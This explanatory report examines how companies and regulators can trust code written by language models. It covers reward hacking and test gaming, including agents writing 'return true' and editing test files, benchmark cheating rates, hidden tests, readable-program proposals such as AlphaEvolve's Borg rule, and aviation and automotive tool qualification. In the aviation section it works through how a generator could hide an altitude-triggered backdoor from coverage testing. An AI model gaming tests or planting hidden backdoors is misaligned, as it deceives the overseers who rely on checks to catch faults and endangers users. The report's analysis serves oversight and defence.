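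$$\frac{0.001\,(1-g)}{g + 0.001\,(1-g)}.$$

| Share of attempts that are good | Chance that the accepted program is bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

The same check is excellent for an easy task and worse than a coin toss for a task the generator can almost never do. A company that receives only the final, successful attempt cannot tell these cases apart, so it should record how many attempts failed before it.

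Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the error message and changes its code in response. The message can help the agent find the mistake, or only help it find a way around the check. Precautions against this are needed only if the checker is unsound. One is to limit the number of attempts and send the task to a person when they run out. Another is to hold back a final set of tests that can be run on the code only once.

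### Test gaming and hidden tests

In reinforcement learning, a model also makes a great many attempts to pass checks. Developers who train models on programming tasks have therefore begun to encounter *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains. In code, reward hacking takes the form of test gaming.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models. Its test puts agents into 25 scenarios and measures how often they exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9%.

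The choice of generator matters, but cheating rates depend on the test scenarios. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, while Grok cheated 78% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. On the academic *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. A company can't tell from these rates how often a model will cheat on the company's work.

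Even a 0.8% chance of cheating is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent has 100 opportunities and an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each, the chance that it cheats at least once is 55%.

Hiding the tests from the generator prevents the simplest kind of cheating, which is to store copies of the invoices the tests will request. The generator has to write code that works for any invoice, and the easiest way to do so is usually to write code that performs the task.

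*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could cheat by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. An AI judge was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved on it only slightly. One difficulty with hidden tests is that an honest but faulty program fails them too, so a failure does not show whether the agent cheated. That matters to a researcher counting cheats, but a company deciding whether to release the code should reject it either way.

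Hidden tests also become less useful with reuse, because each failure reported to the generator provides some information about the test. After enough attempts, this feedback reveals what the test checks.

### StrongDM and Amazon

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, relies on hidden tests instead of human reviewers. In February 2026 its three-person AI team described a "software factory" in which people must not write or review the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* reports that the company's agents had earlier passed tests by writing `return true`, a line that reports success without doing anything. The team then wrote scenarios describing how customers would use the product and hid them from the coding agents. It also built working copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it could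 run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

This is far more testing than most software gets. But a language model judges whether each scenario would have satisfied the customer, and Stanford Law School points out that the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it may share blind spots. The evidence on shared errors supports that objection. The scenarios also follow what customers are likely to do rather than what an intruder would try, which is a serious gap for a company that sells security software.

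After a series of outages, Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes", but Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the outages. Both could be true, because an AI tool can contribute to a change without writing the code, for example by giving an engineer bad advice. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is dangerous, and Amazon's adoption of the rule doesn't show that senior approval would have prevented them.

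A senior engineer who reads the invoice function has a good chance of noticing a line that compares the request with a strange fixed string. StrongDM's scenarios would almost certainly never contain that string. But the engineer's approval is useful only if they read the code, and the reviewers that He and colleagues studied commented on about three changes a month, no matter how many arrived.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want a human involved at every step. Some people discussing StrongDM's approach online argue that humans should review only selected concerns. That is the most practical of these positions for a company whose reviewers are already overloaded. An engineer's time is better spent on the twenty lines of code that decide who may see an invoice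 than on the two thousand that lay it out on the page, where mistakes are easier to see and do less harm.

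## Can an opaque system write programs simple enough to trust?

A person can read twenty lines of code closely, so one way to make review easier is to ask the generator for a program that short. This works for some narrow tasks. For example, Google runs a generated rule of a few lines across its data centres, which recovers computing capacity that would otherwise be wasted. The rule is easy to trust partly because engineers can read it and partly because its task is so limited, but larger programs seldom have either advantage.

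### A readable program in place of the model

Skalse's 2023 post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, proposes having the opaque model write a readable program that then produces the answers in the model's place. People who understand the program can trust its answers even if they cannot check each one.

To rule out homeopathic advice, the model in Skalse's medical example could write an *expert system*, a program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules. One rule might recommend penicillin for a sore throat with a positive strep test. If every rule picks a treatment from a list of 200, and homeopathy is not on the list, then no combination of symptoms can lead to a homeopathic recommendation. A reader can establish this without testing any inputs.

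A company doesn't need a readable program to guarantee that every answer comes from a fixed list. It could keep the opaque model and reject any answer that is not on the list. Readable rules help with harder questions, such as whether the system ever recommends penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. A reader can look for an allergy check before every rule that recommends penicillin, but nobody would know where to look for one in a neural network.

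### Constructability and mediated control

In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon proposed building whole AI systems in this way, a method they call *constructability*. Mistakes are corrected by changing plain code rather than a network's weights. A language model proposes each change, and people and other models review it before merging it. The version history records when each behaviour entered the system and why.

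The language model writing the code would be powerful and unproven, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory. It would write many narrow programs, such as one that lets a household robot wash dishes and another that lets it walk the dog. Auditors would read the code with AI help, test each part separately and try the system in simulation. Only the audited code would leave the laboratory, and it would not keep learning afterwards. Segerie and Gédéon cite the database SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code, as evidence that testing can provide considerable assurance without proofs.

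Segerie and Gédéon consider their argument for safety weaker than the one for feasibility. As a working hypothesis, they neglect "deep deception", in which the coding model deliberately hides something from its auditors. Skalse relies on a similar assumption. Readable code makes such deception harder, but neither proposal shows how much harder.

*A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes a similar plan for systems such as power plants and air traffic control. People in these fields follow checklists because human judgment varies. Rivelli finds it paradoxical to hand the same work to language models, which are also probabilistic. Under "mediated control", an AI system would design deterministic algorithms, people would decide whether to use them, and conventional computers would run them. The AI system would have to explain its reasoning in comments and write the code in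 modules that engineers can test separately. The finished program would also be monitored.

Determinism adds less safety than Rivelli suggests. An invoice function with a backdoor is deterministic, since it releases any invoice every time it receives the secret string. A language model also becomes deterministic, in principle, if it always picks the most probable token, but this makes it no easier to understand. The safety benefit comes from reading and verifying the algorithm. The comments help little with this, because a generator that hides a backdoor can also write a reassuring comment above it.

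### Are readable programs too weak?

Some readers of Skalse's post doubted that such programs could compete with neural networks. Skalse replied that the main problem with older expert systems was the labour needed to build them, more than their performance. A large team of experts spent four years building IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Many language models working together might do 1,000 years' worth of work over a weekend. Skalse would also accept some loss of performance in return for transparency.

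Chess gives an idea of the size of that loss. Segerie and Gédéon point out that the chess program Stockfish rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo rating scale while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. In those years it judged positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. That announcement introduced a neural network as an alternative. The old formula was about 250 points weaker, and the developers deleted it in August 2023, according to the Stockfish wiki, which a post on the chess site Lichess quotes (*sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*). The Elo formula turns a lead of 250 points into an expected score of

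$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-250/400}} \approx 0.81,$$

or about 81 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. So by the time Segerie and Gédéon used the example, Stockfish's own developers had given up the readable part. But the readable version was already far stronger than any human player, and a company without a rival to beat might gladly give up 250 points.

Language models have since become much better at writing such programs. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated environments and asked it to write programs that act in them. The programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method on 15 of 16 tasks. In one task, finding a key and opening a door, the agent needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach the target, while the most efficient learning method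 needed 400,000. People can also read the resulting rules. For example, in a simulated battle, a long-range unit retreats when the nearest close-combat enemy is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after an attack.

The programs did worse where success depends on precise movement. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, with only recorded data to learn from, they averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method. On six tasks with a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8. For one running task, the agent's program relied on a statistical model that predicts movements from recorded examples, so having the policy in code did not make it readable. The agent could also read the source code of each simulated world. It would rarely have that advantage elsewhere, and would not have it when treating patients.

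In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) found a closer contest when Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote programs to play 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged 0.870 points, against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 playing the games itself with a high reasoning setting. But GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three. Lou and colleagues did not try this with two-player games, which usually require a search through the opponent's possible replies.

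Readable programs are weakest at perception. Segerie and Gédéon built a flower recogniser from very small networks, each trained to find one part, such as a petal or a stem. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, while a single conventional network of modest size scored 92%. Swapping the petal network for another caused no noticeable loss, which is some evidence that people could review and repair such a system part by part. But they had to sort the pieces of the training images by hand, because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

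### Does every task have a readable solution?

One reader of Skalse's post objected that all known intelligent behaviour comes from brains and neural networks, and that its inner workings may be too complex for anyone to understand except in outline. Skalse does not know whether a readable program could do, for example, a chief executive's job. But he argues that if no such program can exist, then *strong interpretability*, a full understanding of how a network does a task, must also be impossible for that job, because a full written explanation of the network would itself be a readable program for doing it.

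This is a good answer to anyone who rejects Skalse's proposal and hopes to understand networks completely, but it gives no reason to think that either approach will succeed. It also doesn't count against partial interpretability, since a probe that detects pasted database queries could work in a network that nobody can fully explain. Skalse also concedes that finding a readable program may be infeasibly hard even where one exists.

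Another commenter compared explaining a given network with writing and explaining any program that does the job about as well. The second task cannot be harder, because anyone who can explain the network already has a solution. It may be much easier, because the generator can choose a simple design. For chess, it could combine a conventional search with 1,000 small functions that each detect one feature, such as whether White still has both bishops, and a smaller neural network that weighs the features. Skalse agreed that competitive programs would probably need some opaque parts like this network.

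They also discussed what makes a rule readable. The commenter expected a strong chess program to reward some odd features merely because they tend to occur in won games. Skalse had no objection to rules that work on average, provided that people can understand the rule itself, as they understand the advice to solve a maze from the end. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) contains a rule that tests this view. It gives priority to the job with the most work remaining whenever

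$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0.$$

The letters stand for measurements of the current workload. $ST$, for example, is high when some operations take much longer than others. Anyone can calculate the result by hand and see that a high $ST$ counts against this choice, but they can't tell from the formula why the weight is 1.84 rather than 1.5. The formula may still be enough for safety, because the reader can see everything that influences the decision and that no secret string is included.

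### When the rules pile up

A single formula is easy to follow, but a large program may contain thousands of rules. One commenter told Skalse that interesting tasks, such as judging the tone of a text, have so many edge cases that the rules would interact in unexpected ways, and Skalse had no example to the contrary.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes how, when people maintained sets of rules, each new rule fixed one case and broke another, until nobody dared to delete anything. Weng thinks coding agents can now do the maintenance. In one experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.4 wrote a program to play the video game Breakout and, by studying the program's failures, raised its score from 387 to the maximum of 864. To gain the last 25 points, the agent added exceptions for the late game. One shifts the program's estimate of the paddle's position by two pixels after a move,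 but only once the score has reached 432. A reader can follow an exception like that, but a program with thousands of them would be too complicated to follow.

Agents may therefore solve the problem of maintaining these programs while making them harder to read. People used to stop adding rules when they could no longer manage them, but an agent can keep adding them well past that point. Weng recommends simplifying the program regularly and warns against judging its complexity by length, since 80 tangled lines can be harder to maintain than 500 tidy ones.

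A program's length still matters when somebody has to read all of it. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to read them once. Segerie and Gédéon would have AI systems help with the audit, but those systems may miss the same flaws as the system that wrote the code.

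Short programs can be unpredictable too. Rivelli gives the example of *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change according to a few simple rules. The rules are easy to learn, but for some automata the only way to find out what the grid will do is to run it. Rivelli recommends choosing algorithms that people can formally verify, and monitoring the rest as they run.

### Google's scheduling rule

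AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, produced a rule that avoids these problems. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Language models propose changes to the marked parts. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then puts promising ones into later prompts for the models to build on (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

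Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, no new job can use them, and the idle capacity is called *stranded*.

Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

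$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and a higher score makes Borg more likely to choose that machine. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the score falls if the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms lower the score of machines with little room. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, three machines might compare as follows.

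| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The machine with 4 cores and 80 GB of memory rightly comes last, because two jobs of this kind would occupy all its cores and leave 64 GB unused.

Because the rule is so short, a reader can also find its weaknesses. If a job needed no memory, $m$ would be zero and the program would divide by zero. The variable names are also misleading, because they contain the word "residual", which suggests leftover capacity, when the numbers are the shares the job would take. The name does no harm in a formula this short, but it could easily mislead someone reviewing a program of 10,000 lines.

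During the search, Google scored each candidate in a simulator, using records of past workloads and capacity across its data centres. It then tested the chosen rule on recent data not used in the search, to check that the rule had not merely adapted to the old records. The rule beat the one already in use, so Google introduced it on all its machines, where measurements agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google reported this figure itself, but it measures the intended benefit directly in production, which few of the tests of generated code do.

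### Why a bad score only wastes capacity

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and to have room for the job. Even if it gave the worst of them the highest score, the job would still run on a machine that can handle it. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction". The protection is the same whether a bad score comes from a mistake or from sabotage.

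The rule also has very little information to misuse. It receives only four numbers, the job's two requirements and the machine's two free amounts, and none of them identifies the job's owner. This makes it hard for a saboteur to use the rule to place a victim's job on the same machine as a spying program. An oddly precise memory request could identify the spying program, but the rule would then need an exception for that number, and anyone can see that it has none.

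These limits apply to the score, not to everything the code might do. A rule that crashed or never finished could stop Borg from placing any jobs, so the surrounding software must be able to keep running without it.

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the ranking. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the difference in performance. Borg's preliminary check would have limited the harm from a bad network in the same way, so the jobs' safety did not depend on the code being readable. Readability helps when something looks wrong, because an engineer who wonders why a job landed on a certain machine can recalculate the score in a minute.

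### When the generated code could give wrong answers

Google has also used AlphaEvolve where a mistake could do more than waste capacity. It checked those results differently.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What a mistake could do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for ranking machines | Waste capacity | Borg first selects suitable machines |
| Rule for dividing up a matrix calculation | Slow the calculation | Other code does the arithmetic |
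| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Give wrong results | Verification and review by chip designers |
| Low-level code for part of a language model | Give wrong results | Random tests, then experts' confirmation for all inputs |

The matrix calculation is part of training Gemini. A *kernel*, a small program tuned to a particular chip, multiplies large tables of numbers by splitting them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve's rule chooses the size of the tiles. A poor choice slows the calculation but does not change the result. Google developed the rule on half of the table sizes it had collected and tested it on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

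The circuit is different because AlphaEvolve rewrote the part that does the arithmetic. It removed unnecessary bits, but if they had been needed, the chip could have produced wrong answers. The change was small, and Google's other design tools independently found the same saving. A later change may have been harder to judge by eye. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update a year later, chief scientist Jeff Dean calls a circuit design that went into the next generation of chips "so counterintuitive yet efficient". Even if engineers can read such a circuit, they still need to check that it computes the same results as the old one.

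The same update describes new rules for deciding which data to remove from a *cache*, a small, fast store that holds copies of data. AlphaEvolve found them in two days, whereas earlier work had taken people months. Here, too, a bad choice normally only causes a delay, because the computer can fetch the data again from slower storage.

### How far does the pattern extend?

AlphaEvolve can work on programs of up to a few hundred lines, and most software is far longer. A company can still limit what the generated parts of a large program can do. In the invoice service, a short piece of code could confirm that the customer owns the invoice, then pass only that invoice to the generated code that lays out the page. If the layout code cannot reach the database or the network and keeps nothing between requests, its 2,000 lines cannot release another customer's invoice, even in response to a secret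 string. Reviewers can then concentrate on the short check and the limits on the layout code.

The layout code could still print the wrong amount or a criminal's bank account number. The restriction protects confidentiality but not the page's accuracy, which needs separate checks.

Before relying on a restriction, an organization should consider the worst choice it still permits. For Google, that is the least efficient of several suitable machines, but for a hospital, the worst treatment on an approved list could kill the patient. The hospital could add a filter that excludes treatments according to the patient's allergies, age and other medicines. But each exclusion moves more of the medical judgment into the filter, and eventually the filter becomes the hard part to get right.

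A generator can also write the filter that checks its output. Lou and colleagues started from a chess competition where illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. They had the model write code that checks each proposed move and asks for another if the move is illegal. They did this for 145 games and found no illegal moves in ten test runs of 1,000 steps per game.

That is enough evidence for a game. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 steps without a failure would support an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate if the steps were independent, but moves in the same game are not. A filter that protects something valuable needs stronger evidence, because everything behind it depends on it. Borg's check for suitable machines was in place before AlphaEvolve wrote its rule. But if the same generator writes both the filter and the code it restrains, the company should ask for a proof that the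 filter is correct. For chess, the company could write down the rules and have the generator prove that the filter follows them. For medicines, somebody would first have to list every condition under which each medicine is dangerous.

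## What do safety-critical industries require of tools that write code?

If a software tool's error could reach the product unnoticed, safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require the manufacturer to show first that the tool is dependable enough for the job. If somebody fully checks the tool's output, the manufacturer has to show much less, and often nothing. The formal process of accepting a tool for a stated use under one of these standards is called *tool qualification*.

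The rule applies to how a team uses a tool, so the same tool may need qualification in one project and not in another. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that typical aircraft projects use an unqualified compiler because testing the compiled software also checks the compiler's work. A formally verified compiler such as CompCert would give more assurance, but the rule does not require one.

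### Aircraft

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and its companion for tools is DO-330. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

Each piece of software has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. That effect could be catastrophic for level A software and would be minor for level D. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software must meet 26. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

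A tool that replaces or reduces a required activity, without anybody verifying its output, falls under one of three criteria:

1. The output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. Code generators belong here.
2. The tool could only miss an error, but the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other checks.
3. The tool could only miss an error, and it replaces nothing beyond the check it performs.

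The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL).

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has only 14. At TQL-5 the manufacturer needs no information about how the developer built the tool. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at levels A and B. DO-178C uses several successive checks to catch errors, so dropping one means relying more on the tool.

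### Cars and industrial controls

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, starts with two judgments about each use of a tool. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the tool cannot introduce or miss an error that matters, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

Together these give a *tool confidence level* (TCL). TI1 always leads to TCL1. With TI2, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3. Only tools at TCL2 or TCL3 require qualification.

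Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls it the lowest level of confidence that the team *requires* in the tool. The second reading makes more sense, because at TCL1 other checks would catch the tool's mistakes. A generator that often writes faulty code can therefore be TCL1, but the team has to justify the TD1 claim, for example with laborious reviews or a second, redundant tool.

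*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI system that reviews software requirements for NVIDIA's vehicle operating system. Di Miscio and Saracino expect it to be classified as TI2 and TD1, and therefore TCL1. The system cannot edit a requirement, people make the decisions, and its findings may not serve as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. They want AI to be consistently reliable as a reviewer before anyone lets it create anything.

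The design is cautious, but the TD1 claim is weak in one respect. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool partly by the tens of thousands of engineering days that manual review would take. If people can't do all that review themselves, they are less likely to catch what the AI misses. The presentation itself lists complacency as a risk, and the TD1 classification is the developers' expectation rather than an assessor's verdict.

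The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools into three classes by what they produce. T1 covers tools whose output cannot contribute to the running program, such as text editors. T2 covers testing and verification tools, which can miss a fault but not create one. T3 covers tools whose output contributes directly or indirectly to the running program, such as compilers. A language model that writes code for a valve controller belongs in T3.

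For a T3 tool, the manufacturer needs evidence from a record of successful use, validation, or both that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the manufacturer must have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults would cause. Like the aviation rule, this second option lets a team use a doubtful tool if the team can deal with its mistakes.

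### Could anyone qualify a language model?

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a function that limits how fast an airliner's elevator moves. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The function runs 50 times a second. It receives the current command $u$ and the pilot's target $v$, both in degrees, and returns

$$u' = u + \max(-0.5,\ \min(0.5,\ v - u)).$$

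The command can therefore change by at most 0.5 degrees per cycle, or 25 degrees a second. We assume that a failure could be catastrophic, which makes this level A software. If the team installed the model's code without verifying it, the model would fall under criterion 1 and need qualification at TQL-1.

Manufacturers qualify conventional code generators, which turn engineering diagrams into source code. According to Pothon, the developer must write down every rule the tool uses to translate its input into code, verify that the rules are correct, and test that the tool follows them. A rule might state that a block marked "add" becomes `a + b`. The aim is to ensure that what is in the diagram is in the code.

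Nobody could write such a list for a language model, because its input is usually English and no document defines which programs correctly translate an English request. Even a request to translate code may be incomplete. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, three leading models of the time translated a C function into Python. The function adds 1 to a whole number, and all three models gave the obvious answer, `n + 1`. But C does not define what happens when the result is too large for its number type, while Python produces a larger number. The models could not have known what the original programmer intended. A newer model might mention the difference, but a qualified translator would need a written rule for it.

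Another difference, which Trail of Bits emphasizes most, is that a language model may give different code for the same request. This is the easier problem to solve. A manufacturer could make the output repeatable by freezing a downloaded model and always picking the most probable token, though the output could still be wrong.

Freezing the model would also deal with updates, but the manufacturer would be left using an old model while competitors adopted newer ones. After a change to a qualified tool, the manufacturer has to analyse the effects and repeat any verification they make necessary. Siemens warns that no certificate can cover future versions. Since nobody can predict the effects of a model update, a manufacturer that updated the model would have to repeat most of the work.

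TQL-1 also requires testers to show that their tests exercise the tool's own code thoroughly. This requirement would mean little for a language model, which runs largely the same arithmetic for every request. A few prompts might exercise nearly all of the code and leave the weights that determine the answer almost untested.

### Verifying the function instead

If the team verifies the generated function, it does not need to qualify the generator. The function must still meet the level A objectives, whether a person or a tool wrote it.

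Engineers must first trace requirements in both directions, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes. They trace the limit of 25 degrees a second to a low-level requirement of 0.5 degrees per cycle, and that requirement to particular lines of code. They must also trace every line of code back to a requirement. If the model has added a helpful feature that nobody requested, the team must remove it or justify it with a new requirement.

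The tests come from the requirements too. For this function, they would include targets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 degrees from the current command, in both directions. While the tests run, a tool measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that they exercise. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "the sensor works *and* the aircraft is airborne", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

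A code generator could easily write tests that reach every line of its own code, but those tests might only confirm the code's existing behavior. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski insists on measuring coverage with tests based on the low-level requirements. He adds that testing each function in isolation does not show how functions pass data to one another.

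Tracing and coverage were meant to catch accidental errors, but they also make sabotage harder. Suppose the generator adds a branch that removes the limit when the altitude is exactly 10,007 feet. Tests based on the requirements would be unlikely to use that altitude, so the coverage results would show that the branch never ran, and somebody would have to explain it. The invoice service's ordinary tests don't flag code that never ran.

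A more careful saboteur could avoid the branch. With $h$ as the altitude in whole feet, the code could calculate the limit as

$$0.5 + 20\,\bigl(1 - \min(1,\ |h - 10{,}007|)\bigr).$$

This equals 0.5 at every altitude except 10,007 feet, where it is 20.5. If other tests have already exercised the shared minimum and absolute-value functions, a single test at any altitude covers the line. Even 200 tests at different altitudes, chosen at random from 45,000, would have a 0.4% chance of including 10,007 feet. A reviewer should still object that no requirement mentions altitude, but the trick would be harder to spot in a function that legitimately uses altitude.

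A proof that $u'$ never differs from $u$ by more than 0.5 would rule it out. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that the FAA recognises, covers such formal methods. But if nobody independently checks the proof tool's result, the tool itself needs qualification.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combines the two kinds of tool. A language model drafts Java code, established modelling and verification tools check it, and the developer never has to read the formal models. Wei and Zhu call the resulting evidence "a step toward certification", which is fair because somebody still has to confirm that the formal models match both the code and the requirements.

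### What regulators have published

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that AI-based tools may not require qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is the existing rule applied to AI. EASA also warns that merely putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, though this warning concerns AI systems in operation.

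Most of the new aviation work on AI concerns AI inside the product. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it released for comment a concept paper extending its guidance to advanced automation. SAE and EUROCAE are jointly preparing an AI standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If a language model wrote the code that controls an airliner's elevators, the airliner would still contain only ordinary code, so a standard for products containing AI does not obviously apply to it.

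ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (June 2026) listed ED-324 as planned for publication at the end of 2026. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also pointed to ISO 22440, a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft's scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, which makes it more relevant to code generators than ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-117* gives 30 June 2029 as the target date for the revision of DO-330.

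The FAA's policy on generative AI, *Generative AI Tools and Services*, covers the agency's own staff and contractors, who must review AI-produced content before publishing it. Its roadmap for AI safety covers airborne and ground systems. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA sees a need for a new approach to AI in these systems because designers can normally explain every part of a design readily, and AI departs from that norm.

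The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on medical devices that contain AI. Its rules for development tools are more general. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, with effort proportionate to the risk. A company that uses a code generator would have to decide how to apply that requirement to a tool whose output varies.

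Public evidence of certified products with AI-written code is scarce. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer using an AI coding assistant to write software, but does not establish that any of the code runs on aircraft. However, a manufacturer that verifies all of a generator's output claims no certification credit for the generator, so the public might never learn that it used one.

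### The Cyber Resilience Act

Most software has no equivalent of DO-178C. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to accounting programs. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's security, and the act makes no exception for code that an AI system wrote.

Before selling a product, manufacturers must assess its security risks and make sure it contains no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also take care when using third-party components, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and meet most other requirements from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is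 higher.

The act excludes certified aviation products, as well as cars and medical devices that have their own EU rules. It would cover an invoice program that a company sells to other firms, but generally not a service that exists only as a website. The act gives manufacturers a strong reason to check generated code, but it does not specify how much evidence about a generator is enough. The phrase "known exploitable vulnerabilities" also excludes a backdoor that nobody has found.

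### Are the existing rules enough?

A good argument for keeping the current rules is that nobody qualifies human programmers. They misread requirements, vary from day to day and leave for other jobs, and a few might be malicious. DO-178C deals with this by requiring verification of the code they write. The same logic applies when a language model writes the code, and EASA's position follows directly from it.

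Being too strict also has drawbacks. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) examines uses of language models across safety-critical engineering and warns against unwarranted rejection as well as over-reliance. It classifies uses by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is, which would let a company apply stricter safeguards where they matter.

The objection is that the rules assume errors are accidental, and a long record of clean results is good evidence against accidental errors. Pothon describes how a team may propose dropping certain later checks if a checking tool's service history shows that those checks never find anything. If a generator hides its flaws from those checks, the same record would lead the team to remove a safeguard it needs.

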